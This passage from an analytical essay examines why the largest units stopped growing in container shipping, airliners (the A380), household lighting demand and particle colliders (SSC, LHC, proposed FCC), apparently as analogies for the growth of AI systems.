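The Strait of Malacca is thus a physical limit on ship size, but it probably has not yet kept ships from growing. Larger ships would reach the limits of the Suez Canal and the ports sooner. Ships 400 metres long and 61 metres wide fit through the canal, and the main ports in Asia and Europe have already paid to handle them. Much longer ships would require some of those ports to adapt again.

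### Alphaliner's case for larger ships

In 2026 the shipping consultancy Alphaliner argued that the plateau could end. The Maritime Executive's *Alphaliner* describes the consultancy's concept, a ship at least 425 metres long that carries 27,500 TEU. It would have one more hold than today's largest ships, and Alphaliner thinks ports already equipped for 24,000-TEU ships could handle it. Rising fuel prices and carbon charges would make the saving at sea more valuable, especially on the longest routes.

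Alphaliner also expects the largest companies to have enough cargo. A weekly service needs about ten similar ships, and a few very large ships would be hard to fill if the rest of the fleet were small. But the world's container fleet grew from 23.2 million TEU at the start of 2020 to 34.1 million, according to Global Maritime Hub's *Could 27,500 teu vessels redefine container ship capacity?*. Alphaliner thinks most of the leading companies could in theory run a full set of the new ships from 2030.

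No company appears to have ordered one by the end of November 2026. DNV, the successor to DNV GL, approved a Chinese state shipbuilder's 27,500 TEU design in principle in September 2024 (WorldCargo News' *27,500 TEU container ship behemoth is born* (2024)). Such approval means only that the design looks feasible. In August 2025, Marina Civil's *The world’s largest containerships* described the ship as already under construction, but The Maritime Executive later reported that no carrier had moved to larger ships.

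Recent orders stay within the existing limit. The Maritime Executive's *Maersk Accelerates Expansion by Ordering Its Largest Vessels* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Maersk confirmed an order for twelve 24,000 TEU ships, its first of that size. Less than a week later the Taiwanese company Yang Ming, whose largest ships carry about 15,600 TEU, announced plans for six. The Maritime Executive's *Yang Ming Surprises Industry with Plans for Ultra-Large Container Vessels* quotes the company as wanting to match "industry standards", which suggests that 24,000 TEU has become a normal size that other companies are trying to reach.

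The present plateau could still be a pause. After the Emma class appeared in 2006, the size record barely moved until 2013 and then rose by almost half. The Megamax ships have now held the record for about as long. In 2017 Malchow extended the industry's exponential growth curve and correctly predicted a 23,000 TEU ship around 2020, but the prediction of 30,000 TEU ships from 2025 was wrong. The limit on length looks more durable because it has held for twenty years, though a single order for a longer ship could end it.

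Smaller ships are becoming more competitive. In February 2026 Maersk ordered eight 18,600 TEU ships that are only 366 metres long (Onat, 2026, *Maersk Orders Eight 18,600 TEU Dual-Fuel Vessels From New Times Shipbuilding*), and by September it had ordered 26 more of that capacity. Another Alphaliner analysis, published by Global Maritime Hub, suggests that new ships of 16,500 to 24,500 TEU could compete on cost per container with the first 400-metre ships of 18,000 to 19,000 TEU while serving more routes.

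Hulls and engines have kept improving, but the largest container ships have barely grown. It is less clear whether shipping has become cheaper overall, because ships also cost more to build and operate now. So container ships are only a partial test of whether cheaper technology keeps producing larger units.

### What Airbus expected from the A380

A Chinese company that took delivery of a record 19,100 TEU ship in 2014 called it the "A380 of the shipping industry", according to Space War's *World's largest container ship leaves Shanghai for Europe* (2014). The European manufacturer Airbus was already struggling to sell the A380, a four-engine airliner with two full passenger decks, and stopped making it in 2021.

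Wilson measured an airliner's size by multiplying its passengers by its range. By that measure, the Boeing 707 of 1958 had a capacity of about 750,000 passenger-kilometres and the Boeing 747-300 of 1983 had about 7 million. The A380 reached 8.4 million in 2007. The record rose more than ninefold in the first 25 years and by only a fifth in the next 24.

Airbus launched the A380 in 2000, expecting air travel to concentrate at large hubs, where passengers change flights. Airports such as London Heathrow had few free take-off and landing slots, so airlines would need more seats on each flight. Airbus forecast that airlines would buy roughly 1,200 very large passenger aircraft over twenty years. Boeing forecast only a few hundred and expected passengers to prefer direct flights between smaller cities.

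Airbus delivered 251 A380s, of which 123 went to one airline, Emirates. The aircraft suited Emirates because its hub in Dubai connects long flights from many parts of the world. Few other airlines had so many passengers passing through one airport, and no American airline bought an A380. In February 2019, after Emirates cut its remaining order, Airbus announced that it would end production. It delivered the last A380 in December 2021. Boeing built fewer than 50 of the passenger version of its competing aircraft, an enlarged 747.

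Airbus kept the A380's wingspan just under 80 metres to fit the largest standard airport parking stands, although a longer, thinner wing would have saved fuel. Some airports still had to widen taxiways and add boarding bridges for the upper deck. The A380's wings also left stronger turbulence than those of other large jets, so air traffic controllers left a longer gap behind it. This weakened the argument that the A380 would save space at crowded airports.

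A larger A380 was technically possible. Airbus had designed the wing with a longer version in mind but never built that version, so the A380 it sold had a larger and heavier wing than it needed.

### How smaller aircraft caught up

Airlines used four-engine aircraft on long ocean flights partly for safety. Under an American rule from 1953, a two-engine airliner had to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, flying on one engine. Engines became much more reliable, and in 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft with good safety records. It extended this to 180 minutes in 1988. In 2014, European regulators approved up to 370 minutes for the Airbus A350.

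San Francisco and Honolulu, for example, are about 2,400 miles apart with no airport between them, so an aircraft at the midpoint is about 1,200 miles from the nearest one. Flying at 460 mph on one engine, it would need about 157 minutes to get there, so a direct flight is allowed under the 180-minute rule but not the 120-minute rule.

This relaxation cannot have surprised Airbus, because two-engine Boeing 777s were already crossing oceans when it launched the A380. A new generation of efficient engines and lighter structures made a bigger difference. Boeing's 787 entered service in 2011 and Airbus's A350 in 2015, and their makers advertised fuel savings of 20 to 25 percent over the aircraft they replaced. By most published estimates, an A380 burned more fuel per seat than either.

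A smaller aircraft is also easier to fill. Suppose an A380 with 525 seats costs 5 percent less per seat to fly than a twin-engine jet, and the smaller jet is 85 percent full. The A380 costs more per passenger once it is less than about 81 percent full, which is about 22 fewer passengers than it would carry at 85 percent. An airline with two smaller aircraft can also offer two departure times or serve two different cities, and can cancel one flight when demand is weak.

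The efficiency gains removed the main reason for buying the larger aircraft, because airlines could get a low cost per seat without filling 500 seats. AI developers sometimes replace a large model with a smaller one for similar reasons. Airbus could have fitted new engines to the A380, as Emirates asked, but did not expect enough orders to pay for the work. The A380 is a more direct test than container ships, since aircraft clearly kept getting cheaper to fly.

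### Growth through more units

Total traffic kept rising in both industries. The container fleet has grown by almost half since 2020 and is likely to keep growing. In March 2026, shipyards had orders for more than 1,350 ships with a combined capacity of 11.8 million TEU (BIMCO, *Container ship order book hits new record high*, 2026).

Those ships average about 8,700 TEU, nearly twice the 4,580 TEU average of the fleet in 2024. The average ship is therefore still getting bigger even though the largest is not. Some of the increase comes from companies moving older large ships to shorter routes when new ones arrive. This may reduce the savings from size, because a ship that crosses the Atlantic spends less of its time at sea, where size saves money, and more of it in port than a ship on a longer route.

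The number of airline passengers rose by about 80 percent between 2007, when the A380 entered service, and 2019, when Airbus decided to stop making it. Airlines met most of that growth by adding aircraft and flights. Boeing has won more than 2,000 orders for the 787, about eight times the number of A380s that Airbus delivered. The largest passenger aircraft either company now sells, Boeing's 777-9, has two engines and about 425 seats.

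## Household lighting and demand that stopped keeping pace

Household lighting has no single largest system to track, so this section follows the electricity each home uses for light. In Britain and the European Union, that use has fallen since the early 2000s while lamps have become far more efficient. This is the best-measured case of demand growing more slowly than efficiency. It is more relevant to total demand for AI than to the size of the largest training run.

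### Three centuries of light in Britain

In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) estimated how much light Britain used from 1711 onwards and what it cost. They measured light in lumen-hours. A wax candle emits about 13 lumens and a 60-watt incandescent bulb about 700, so the bulb provides as much light in an hour as the candle does in about 54. They collected data on the price and use of each fuel, from tallow candles through gas and kerosene to electricity, and used the efficiency of each period's lamps to calculate the price and quantity of light. The figures cover shops, offices and streets as well as homes.

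Between 1800 and 2000, the price of light fell more than 3,000-fold after adjusting for inflation, and light use per person rose more than 10,000-fold. If the price and income elasticities were both 1, light use would be proportional to income and inversely proportional to price. The table compares that prediction with actual light use, using Fouquet and Pearson's rounded figures.

| Period | Fall in the price of light | Change in income per person | Predicted growth in light use per person | Actual growth |
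|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1900 | 32-fold | 1.8-fold | 59-fold | 232-fold |
| 1900–2000 | 100-fold | 5.3-fold | 531-fold | 51-fold |
| 1800–1850 | 3.1-fold | 0.86-fold | 2.6-fold | 12-fold |
| 1850–1900 | 10-fold | 2.1-fold | 22-fold | 20-fold |
| 1900–1950 | 14-fold | 1.7-fold | 23-fold | 12-fold |
| 1950–2000 | 7.2-fold | 3.1-fold | 23-fold | 4.2-fold |

In the nineteenth century, light use grew about four times as much as unit elasticities would predict, but in the twentieth it grew only a tenth as much as they would predict.

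To separate the effects of price and income, Fouquet and Pearson estimated both elasticities over every fifty-year period from 1715–1765 to 1958–2008. For each year, they averaged the estimates from all the periods that included it. The price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s and dropped below 1 around 1900. Since then it has stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, and it was 0.6 around 2000. The income elasticity fell even more, from 3.3 in the 1890s to 0.3 around 2000.

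Under the relation e^(n−1), doubling the efficiency of lamps multiplies energy use by 2^0.7, or 1.62, at an elasticity of 1.7, and by 2^(−0.4), or 0.76, at an elasticity of 0.6. The same improvement that caused backfire in Victorian Britain would therefore cut energy use by about a quarter today, though people would still use about 50 percent more light.

### How far to trust the estimates

The estimated elasticities of demand for light in the late nineteenth century are probably too high. For 1850–1900 they average about 1.45 for price and 2.5 for income, which would imply that light use grew roughly 200-fold, but it actually grew 20-fold.

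Part of the mismatch comes from averaging. The figure for 1860 draws on data from 1810 to 1910, which includes the years when gas lighting first reached most British towns. Every town with more than 10,000 people had a gas company by 1826. Many people could then buy a kind of light that they previously could not get at any price, and the resulting growth can easily appear in a statistical model as a strong response to price or income. The 1850 figure is also uncertain, because Fouquet and Pearson had to extrapolate national gas use until 1881 from London's. An error there would move growth from one half of the century to the other but would not change the total.

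Fouquet and Pearson acknowledge that their elasticities could be artefacts of the method. For some periods between about 1850 and 1870, the method gave large negative income elasticities, which would mean that people bought much less light as they grew richer. They left those results out.

A cruder calculation avoids the statistical model. If the income elasticity was 1 throughout, the price elasticity must have been

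n = ln(growth in light use ÷ growth in income) / ln(fall in price)

This gives an elasticity of 1.4 for the nineteenth century and 0.5 for the twentieth. The exact peak is therefore doubtful, but the change from elastic to inelastic demand appears even without the rolling estimates.

### Why demand weakened

Fouquet and Pearson suggest that gas and kerosene lamps first made it practical to work, study and socialise in the evening, so each improvement in lighting was worth a lot. By about 1950 these activities were part of ordinary life and light had become a necessity. Once a room is bright enough to read in, more lamps add little and may eventually make it unpleasantly bright. Cheaper light also doesn't increase the few hours of darkness that people are awake for each day.

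Light also became too cheap to matter much in a household budget. Multiplying Fouquet and Pearson's prices by the amounts used gives annual spending per person in year-2000 money.

| Year | Spending on light per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £33 | 0.2% |

In 2000, halving the price of light would have saved the average person about £16 a year, hardly enough to change anyone's habits. Between 1950 and 2000, the price fell sevenfold and incomes tripled, yet people spent about 40 percent less on light. Because cost efficiency kept improving while spending fell, lighting provides a direct test that American steam units and reactors could not.

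*Consumer Surplus from Energy Transitions*, a later study by Fouquet, estimates what light was worth to British consumers beyond what they paid for it. This benefit rose as a share of the economy until the 1950s and then declined. That pattern fits the idea of satisfied demand, but it is not independent evidence because the calculation uses Fouquet's earlier estimates of income elasticity.

Light use per person still quadrupled between 1950 and 2000. Total use was fairly flat in the last quarter of the century, then began to rise again. By 2000 the average person used 13 million lumen-hours a year, as much as a 100-watt, 1,600-lumen incandescent bulb produces when lit for 22 hours a day. (Fouquet and Pearson give four hours, but they assume a bulb about six times as bright.) Most of that light must have come from several lamps burning at once, including those in workplaces and streets.

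The point at which demand weakens also depends on income, since a family with one dim lamp has many uses for a second. Fouquet and Pearson cite a review that put the rebound for household lighting at 5–20 percent, based mostly on studies of rich countries. Another researcher estimated a rebound of 50–200 percent in poor rural households in India in the 1990s.

### The argument that demand has not saturated

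Jeffrey Tsao, Paul Waide and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2010, partly from the same British data. They combined it with figures from six continents and found that light use per person was proportional to income divided by the price of light:

light use = β × income / price

Both elasticities are then 1, and people always spend the same share of income on light, which Tsao and colleagues put at 0.72 percent. They found no sign of saturation even in rich countries. They thought earlier studies had found lower elasticities because those studies covered only months or years, too short for people to invent new uses for light. This is a serious objection to short studies, but not to Fouquet and Pearson's, which covers three centuries.

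The formula fits well partly because the data span a wide range. Light use per person varies more than 100,000-fold in the sample, so a line can pass close to all the points on a logarithmic chart and still be wrong by a factor of three or four at any one of them. With Fouquet and Pearson's British figures, the formula gives only about a third of actual light use in 1900 and nearly four times the actual figure in 2000. We would expect these errors if demand was elastic at first and became inelastic later.

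Tsao and colleagues also projected that cheap LEDs could increase the world's light use tenfold by 2030 and double the energy used for lighting. Energy use has not followed that projection so far. The International Energy Agency's *The next wave of LED lighting* (2026) puts electricity use for lighting in buildings and outdoors at about 2,200 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 8 percent of the world's electricity. Over the previous decade, the electricity used to light buildings stayed roughly stable while floor area grew by more than 20 percent.

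If the formula held, better lamps would leave electricity use unchanged, and rising incomes would increase it in proportion. The world economy grew by roughly a third over that decade, so with steady electricity prices, lighting should have used about a third more electricity. It did not, which counts against unit elasticities, although the test is loose because electricity prices changed.

Light use still grew quickly. The IEA estimates that with the lamps of a decade ago, indoor lighting would now use about 70 percent more electricity. Since electricity use barely changed, people must be using about 1.7 times as much light as a decade ago, or about 40 percent more per square metre. Tsao and colleagues were right that the world wanted much more light, but so far they have been wrong about how much energy it would take.

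### LEDs in British and American homes

British homes used about 14 TWh for lighting in 2017, roughly a third less than in 2002, according to the Open University's *Energy in buildings*. A later edition gives the same figure for 2019. The number of households grew over this period, so use per household fell by more.

Lighting use per home is less certain. The UK government's *Lighting Report*, based on a survey of 250 English homes in 2010–11, projected that converting 80 percent of lights to low-energy bulbs would save about 230 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year per home by 2024 and bring use down to about 290. That implies a starting level of about 520 kWh. But the 14 TWh used for lighting in 2019, divided among some 28 million households, is still about 500 kWh each, even though many homes had already changed their bulbs. The two figures are even harder to reconcile because the survey covered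 only owner-occupiers, whose homes tend to be larger than average.

One reason for the discrepancy is that nobody meters lighting separately in most homes. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy Consumption in the UK (ECUK) 2025* (2025) explains that most official figures for particular uses of energy come from models. In the same edition, the department dropped its detailed tables on electrical products because many of the models behind them were out of date.

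The figure for total household electricity use is more reliable because it comes from suppliers' records. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 5* (2026) puts it at 96.2 TWh in 2025, 2.6 percent more than in 2024 but 7.1 percent less than in 2019. The department attributes part of the longer decline to more efficient lighting and appliances. High energy prices also reduced use after 2021, so lighting explains only some of the fall.

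Odyssee-Mure's *Captive uses of electricity in the EU* reports that lighting's share of the electricity EU homes use for lights and appliances fell from 18 percent in 2000 to 12 percent in 2023. It also reports that lighting electricity per home fell, so growing use of appliances does not fully explain the smaller share.

American homes have changed their bulbs just as quickly. The Energy Information Administration's *More U.S. homes used LEDs over other bulb types for indoor lighting* (2026) reports that 63 percent of households used mostly or only LEDs indoors in 2024, up from 4 percent in 2015. The share that relied mainly on incandescent or halogen bulbs fell from 31 to 10 percent. The 2024 figures come from a survey of nearly 17,000 households, which recorded the bulbs they had but not how long they left them on. The agency plans to release its estimates of energy use in spring 2027.

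### Efficiency, bulb bans and satisfied demand

Three things could have reduced household electricity use for lighting: LEDs need less power, governments banned inefficient bulbs, and people already had most of the light they wanted. The efficiency of LEDs sets how much electricity a home could save, bans affect how soon it changes its bulbs, and demand for light determines how much of the saving it keeps.

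Suppose a home uses 500 kWh a year for halogen bulbs, which produce about 20 lumens per watt, and replaces them all with LEDs that produce 100, a fivefold gain in efficiency. If the price of electricity stays the same and the LEDs cost no more than the old bulbs, the amount of electricity the home then uses for lighting depends on its price elasticity of demand for light.

| Elasticity | Comparable estimate | Light use | Electricity per year |
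|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No response to price | Unchanged | 100 kWh |
| 0.6 | Britain around 2000 | 2.6 times | 263 kWh |
| 1 | Tsao and colleagues | 5 times | 500 kWh |
| 1.7 | Britain in the 1860s | 15 times | 1,543 kWh |

A real household would probably be nearer the top of the table. With the 5–20 percent rebound from the review, it would use 120–180 kWh. The elasticity of 0.6 is higher because it covers the whole economy over decades, long enough for people to build larger houses and for shops to install brighter displays.

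Bans on incandescent bulbs limited which bulbs people could buy without changing how much light they wanted. The European Union finished phasing out ordinary incandescent bulbs in September 2012, and Fouquet and Pearson cite an estimate that this would save 40 TWh a year, about 1.1 percent of the bloc's electricity generation. The ban was useful because households, left to themselves, had adopted compact fluorescent lamps more slowly than experts expected, even though these lamps used about a fifth of the electricity of incandescent bulbs.

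LEDs depended less on bans. In the 2020 survey, 47 percent of US households already used mostly LEDs, but the United States did not begin fully enforcing a minimum standard that ruled out most incandescent bulbs until August 2023. In India, a public programme cut LED prices sharply by buying in bulk, and LEDs now have more than 75 percent of the market. About 110 countries now have minimum efficiency standards for lighting, so researchers have few places left to observe what happens without them.

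The recent fall in British lighting electricity is weak evidence that demand for light is satisfied, because light has hardly become cheaper. A million lumen-hours cost about £2.50 in 2000, according to Fouquet and Pearson, and £2.15 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *The price of lighting has dropped over 99.9% since 1700*, both in 2000 prices. Higher electricity prices cancelled most of the gain from better lamps. When the price of light stays the same, people have no reason to use more of it, so electricity use falls by the full efficiency gain, however sensitive demand is to price.

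The comparison is approximate because the 2023 figure is a five-year average that includes the energy crisis, and the two series may adjust for inflation differently. But the stronger evidence for satisfied demand comes from 1950–2000, when light became much cheaper and people spent less on it.

### Outdoor lighting as a possible exception

The limits on indoor demand apply less outdoors. A porch light or a floodlit car park can stay on while everyone is asleep, and there is always more ground to light. When light is cheap, it is easy to ignore a lamp left on. A 60-watt incandescent bulb left on for twelve hours a night uses 263 kWh a year, which costs about $45 at 17 cents per kWh. A 10-watt LED on the same schedule uses 44 kWh and costs about $7. The EIA estimates that 58 million American homes leave outdoor lights on all night, and that 77 percent of them use at least one LED to do so.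 The survey does not show how many would turn their lights off if they cost more to run.

Satellite images show that artificial light at night rose by about 16 percent worldwide between 2014 and 2022, according to Nature Asia's *Global changes in human-made light emission* (2026), a summary of a study in *Nature*. NASA, which processed the images, gives an increase of 34 percent, but that figure counts only the places that became brighter. Dimming elsewhere offset 18 percentage points of that increase.

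The world's population grew by about 9 percent over those eight years, so the increase per person was only about 7 percent. Particle.news' *Global Night Lights Rose 16% Since 2014, High-Resolution Study Finds*, a summary of the same research, reports that light grew fastest in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia, where many people were getting electricity or better infrastructure for the first time. In Europe it fell by 4 percent, and in France by about 33 percent as many towns switched off their streetlights late at night. The satellite evidence suggests that outdoor lighting follows much the same pattern as indoor lighting, growing quickly where people have little light and growing slowly or declining where they have plenty.

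Observations from the ground suggest otherwise. In 2023 Christopher Kyba and colleagues analysed about 51,000 reports from volunteers, mostly in Europe and North America, who compared the stars they could see with star maps. They estimated that the night sky brightened by nearly 10 percent a year between 2011 and 2022, enough to double its brightness in about eight years.

The two methods measure different things, which could explain much of the gap. The satellite's sensor does not detect blue light, which white LEDs emit and older orange streetlamps mostly do not, so a town that switches to LEDs can look darker from space while its sky gets brighter. The satellite also misses much of the light that lamps and signs send sideways, which scatters in the air and hides the stars. The volunteers' reports are also imperfect, because a change in the colour of light can make the sky look brighter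 without any increase in the total amount of light.

Neither method measures electricity. If the satellite figure of 16 percent is right, outdoor lighting used more electricity in 2022 than in 2014 only if lamp efficiency rose by less than 16 percent. Many cities replaced old streetlamps with LEDs in those years, so light may have increased while electricity use fell. Better lamps would be much less likely to offset the faster growth that Kyba and colleagues estimated. The News' *Satellite data shows Earth is getting ever brighter at night* attributes some of the dimming to regulation and efforts to limit light pollution, as well as to the switch to LEDs. In those places, public policy rather than satisfied demand was at least partly responsible for holding outdoor lighting down.

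## Particle colliders and the limits of a budget

A particle collider accelerates two beams of subatomic particles in opposite directions and steers them into each other. Some of the collision energy turns into new particles, and heavier particles take more energy to make. Physicists therefore treated the machine with the highest collision energy as the flagship. They measure that energy in billions of electronvolts (GeV) or trillions (TeV). The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva holds the record. It reached 7 TeV in 2010 and 13.6 TeV in 2022. Under current plans, no collider will go much higher before the 2070s.

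### The Livingston chart

The American physicist Stanley Livingston plotted the energy of record accelerators against the year they opened. The points fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means that energy grew roughly exponentially. Palmer's *High Energy Colliders* puts the rate at about 33-fold per decade over six decades, or a doubling every two years.

That figure refers to "equivalent beam energy", the energy a single beam would need to produce the same collisions by hitting a stationary target. When a proton of energy E hits a proton at rest, most of the energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The collision energy is only about

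√(2 × E × 0.938 GeV)

where 0.938 GeV is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Collision energy therefore grew as the square root of the figure on the chart, or about 5.7-fold per decade.

| Machine | Year | Collision energy |
|---|---|---|
| Proton Synchrotron (stationary target) | 1959 | about 7 GeV |
| Intersecting Storage Rings | 1971 | about 60 GeV |
| Super Proton Synchrotron, as a collider | 1981 | 546 GeV |
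| Tevatron | 1987 | 1,800 GeV |
| LHC | 2010 | 7,000 GeV |
| LHC | 2022 | 13,600 GeV |

The Tevatron was at Fermilab, near Chicago, and the other machines belong to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The record collision energy rose thirtyfold in the 16 years to 1987 and less than eightfold in the next 35 years.

New designs kept energies rising each time an old one became too expensive. Before 1952 the beam spread out so much that it needed very bulky magnets. *Collider Experiment* describes how an alternating arrangement of magnetic fields, invented that year, removed this limit. Colliding two beams was an even bigger step, since a 7 TeV proton beam produces a collision energy of only 0.11 TeV against a stationary target but 14 TeV against an identical beam. Superconducting magnets, first used in an accelerator at the Tevatron, then made stronger fields affordable, which mattered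 because the energy of a proton ring of a given size is proportional to its magnetic field.

In 1954 Enrico Fermi imagined an accelerator that circled the Earth. By extending the trend, he estimated that physicists could build it in 1994 for $170 billion, according to *The International Linear Collider* (2007). Fermi's machine would have fired particles at a stationary target, with a collision energy of about 3 TeV. The LHC reaches more than four times that energy and cost roughly $10 billion in total.

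Physicists wanted each collider to reach several times the energy of the last because small increases lead to few discoveries. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* points out that the masses of the known particles are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each multiplication of the energy by a fixed factor therefore gives about the same chance of a discovery, so exponential growth in energy brings only steady progress in physics.

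### How a growing target meets a fixed budget

The price of a flagship accelerator is its collision energy multiplied by the cost per unit of energy. In *Future Colliders for Particle Physics*, Zimmermann (2018) estimated that the cost per GeV fell 200-fold between the Proton Synchrotron and the LHC, from about 60 million to 0.3 million Swiss francs in 2008 prices. Collision energy rose about 1,900-fold, counting the LHC at its design energy of 14 TeV. The price of the flagship therefore rose about 9.5-fold, from roughly 0.44 billion to 4.2 billion francs. The true increase was larger because CERN reused a tunnel dug for an earlier collider.

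Suppose that energy is multiplied by G each decade and the cost per unit of energy is divided by H. The price is then multiplied by G/H each decade. If it starts at P₀, it reaches a ceiling B after

t = 10 × ln(B/P₀) / ln(G/H) years

The example below uses G = 5.7, the historical rate, and H = 3, which is close to the rate implied by Zimmermann's 200-fold fall over 49 years. The starting price of $1 billion is invented.

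| Year | Energy | Cost per unit of energy | Price of the flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $1.0 billion |
| 10 | 5.7 | 0.33 | $1.9 billion |
| 20 | 32 | 0.11 | $3.6 billion |
| 30 | 185 | 0.04 | $6.9 billion |
| 40 | 1,056 | 0.01 | $13.0 billion |

If funders will pay at most $10 billion for a collider, the price reaches that limit after 36 years, even though each unit of energy has become about fifty times cheaper by then. Doubling the limit to $20 billion adds only 11 years.

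Once the price of a new collider reaches the budget ceiling, collider energy can still triple every decade, because the cost per unit of energy falls that fast. Growth stops only if efficiency also stalls or funders become less generous.

There are signs that efficiency stalled. Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, derived a cost model from 17 large facilities and concluded that progress in colliders had "slowed down considerably". The Superconducting Super Collider, an American project of the 1980s, for example, had a planned energy a little over 20 times the Tevatron's. Riordan (2016), a physicist and historian of the project, found that it proved nearly 20 times as expensive, so the cost per unit of energy had hardly fallen.

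### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was to collide protons at 40 TeV in an 87-kilometre ring in Texas. President Ronald Reagan approved it in 1987, and his administration presented it as a way to regain leadership from Europe. The estimated cost then rose repeatedly.

| Date | Estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $4.4 billion | Without detectors |
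| Soon afterwards | $5.3 billion | With detectors |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | The most an official said the government would pay |
| 1991 | $8.25 billion | Without $1.2 billion expected from other sources |
| June 1993 | over $11 billion | Total cost |

The first two figures come from *October 1993*, a short history by the American Physical Society. The third comes from *Looking Back* (1993), which the American Institute of Physics published days after the cancellation. The last two come from *Federal Research* (1993), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

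In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331–92 to begin construction. In October 1993 it voted 283–143 to cancel the project, after the builders had spent about $2 billion and dug 30 kilometres of tunnel.

Slow funding caused some of the cost growth. GAO estimated that annual spending limits would lengthen construction and add $1.6–2.4 billion, which alone could explain the increase from the full 1991 figure of $9.45 billion to $11 billion. Congress was therefore reacting partly to cost growth it had helped cause.

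Historians disagree about the main reason the SSC was cancelled. Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, emphasised the end of the Cold War and the pressure to reduce the federal deficit. The vote fits this account, since 81 of the 113 first-term members who voted opposed the collider, and many had campaigned on cutting spending. But the same Congress kept paying for the space station, which cost far more. AIP attributes the station's survival to the larger number of jobs it supported across the country. Spread over ten years, $11 billion was also less than 0.1 percent of federal spending, so the SSC lost political support while the United States could still easily afford it.

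Others blame management. The project had no working system to track costs until 1992, and physicists clashed with engineers recruited from the defence industry. The historian Robert Crease, whose talk Riordan summarised, thought the managers were unprepared for public scrutiny of almost every decision. Bad management probably damaged the SSC's reputation more than its finances. One senator who supported the project said small, scandalous expenses were about the only part of it his colleagues could understand.

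By 2016 Riordan had concluded that the SSC was too large for one country. Other governments had little reason to pay for a machine meant to restore American leadership, and the project never secured major foreign contributions. Early in 1993 the energy secretary wanted President Bill Clinton to ask Japan for $1 billion in a letter. White House staff advised against it because the letter could suggest that the collider mattered more than Japanese aid to Russia. Their advice is good evidence that the SSC was a low priority, but it does not prove that the United States could not have built it alone.

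The physicists also refused to shrink the Superconducting Super Collider. In 1989 Wolfgang Panofsky, a former laboratory director, proposed reducing its energy to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars. An advisory panel insisted on 40 TeV. Its stated reason was to be sure of finding the Higgs boson, a particle predicted by theory. Riordan thinks a 20 TeV collider would probably have avoided cancellation and found the Higgs. CERN found it in 2012 at 7–8 TeV, but in 1990 nobody knew how heavy the particle was.

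### Why the LHC survived

CERN's member states approved the LHC 14 months after Congress cancelled the SSC (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). The LHC's cost also rose, by 54 percent, from 2.8 billion francs in 1996 to 4.3 billion in 2009. CERN absorbed this partly by cutting about 800 permanent jobs. It already had a tunnel and an experienced staff, and it did not have to win a vote in a national legislature every year. Cost growth made the SSC vulnerable, but the LHC's history suggests that a project can survive a large overrun when its funders have made a long-term commitment.

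CERN shut the LHC down in mid-2026 for an upgrade and plans to run it again from 2030 to 2041. The upgrade will greatly increase the number of collisions but leave their energy almost unchanged. The LHC had already produced more collisions each year than all earlier proton colliders did in their lifetimes, so performance kept improving after energy levelled off. Nobody has built a more powerful proton collider than the LHC, so we don't know whether the cost per unit of energy has continued to fall. Colliders therefore don't directly test whether growth can stop while efficiency improves, but they do show that the flagship machine can become more expensive despite a 200-fold efficiency gain.

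### The proposed Future Circular Collider

The next machine CERN wants to build would have a much larger ring but a lower collision energy. The Future Circular Collider (FCC) would start as FCC-ee, which would collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons, at up to 365 GeV in a 91-kilometre tunnel. Electrons radiate energy as they go round a ring, and the loss per lap in millions of electronvolts is

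8.85 × 10⁻⁵ × E⁴ / R

where E is the beam energy in GeV and R the bending radius in kilometres. With a radius of about 10 kilometres, a 182.5 GeV electron would lose roughly 5 percent of its energy on every lap. Doubling its energy would increase the loss sixteenfold. A later proton collider in the same tunnel could reach 100 TeV, but probably not before the mid-2070s.

The scientific case for FCC-ee is that it would allow more precise measurements, because electron collisions are cleaner than proton collisions. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) gives the expected yield as 2.7 million Higgs bosons over 15 years. Small deviations from theory could point to unknown particles and perhaps help explain dark matter. But physicists have no specific new particle to look for, unlike before the LHC, when they were looking for the Higgs boson.

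Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) puts the collider's cost at 15.3 billion francs (about $19 billion), or about 11 times CERN's annual budget. CERN's former director-general said in 2025 that the existing budget could cover 65 percent of the cost, according to Scientific American, which leaves about 5.4 billion francs unfunded. Private donors have pledged $1 billion, or roughly 0.8 billion francs. A reduced version would save 15 percent, or 2.3 billion francs. With both the donations and the savings, CERN would still be about 2.3 billion francs short.

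In *The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky*, Riordan doubts that countries outside CERN will pay the hoped-for third of the cost, since they paid just under 12 percent of the LHC's material costs. If they paid 12 percent of the reduced FCC-ee, the funding gap would shrink to about 0.7 billion francs, so that version may be affordable if CERN's own members keep paying. Riordan would prefer a cheaper plan, such as a new electron collider in the LHC's tunnel for less than €5 billion. It could reach only 240 GeV, which is enough to make Higgs bosons but not to study the top quark.

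CERN's *Future Circular Collider* estimates that every franc spent would return 1.2 francs in economic benefits, for a total of 50 billion francs. This implies a total cost of about 42 billion, presumably including decades of operation. If construction ran over budget by as much as the LHC's did, the extra 8 billion francs would cancel almost all of the net gain.

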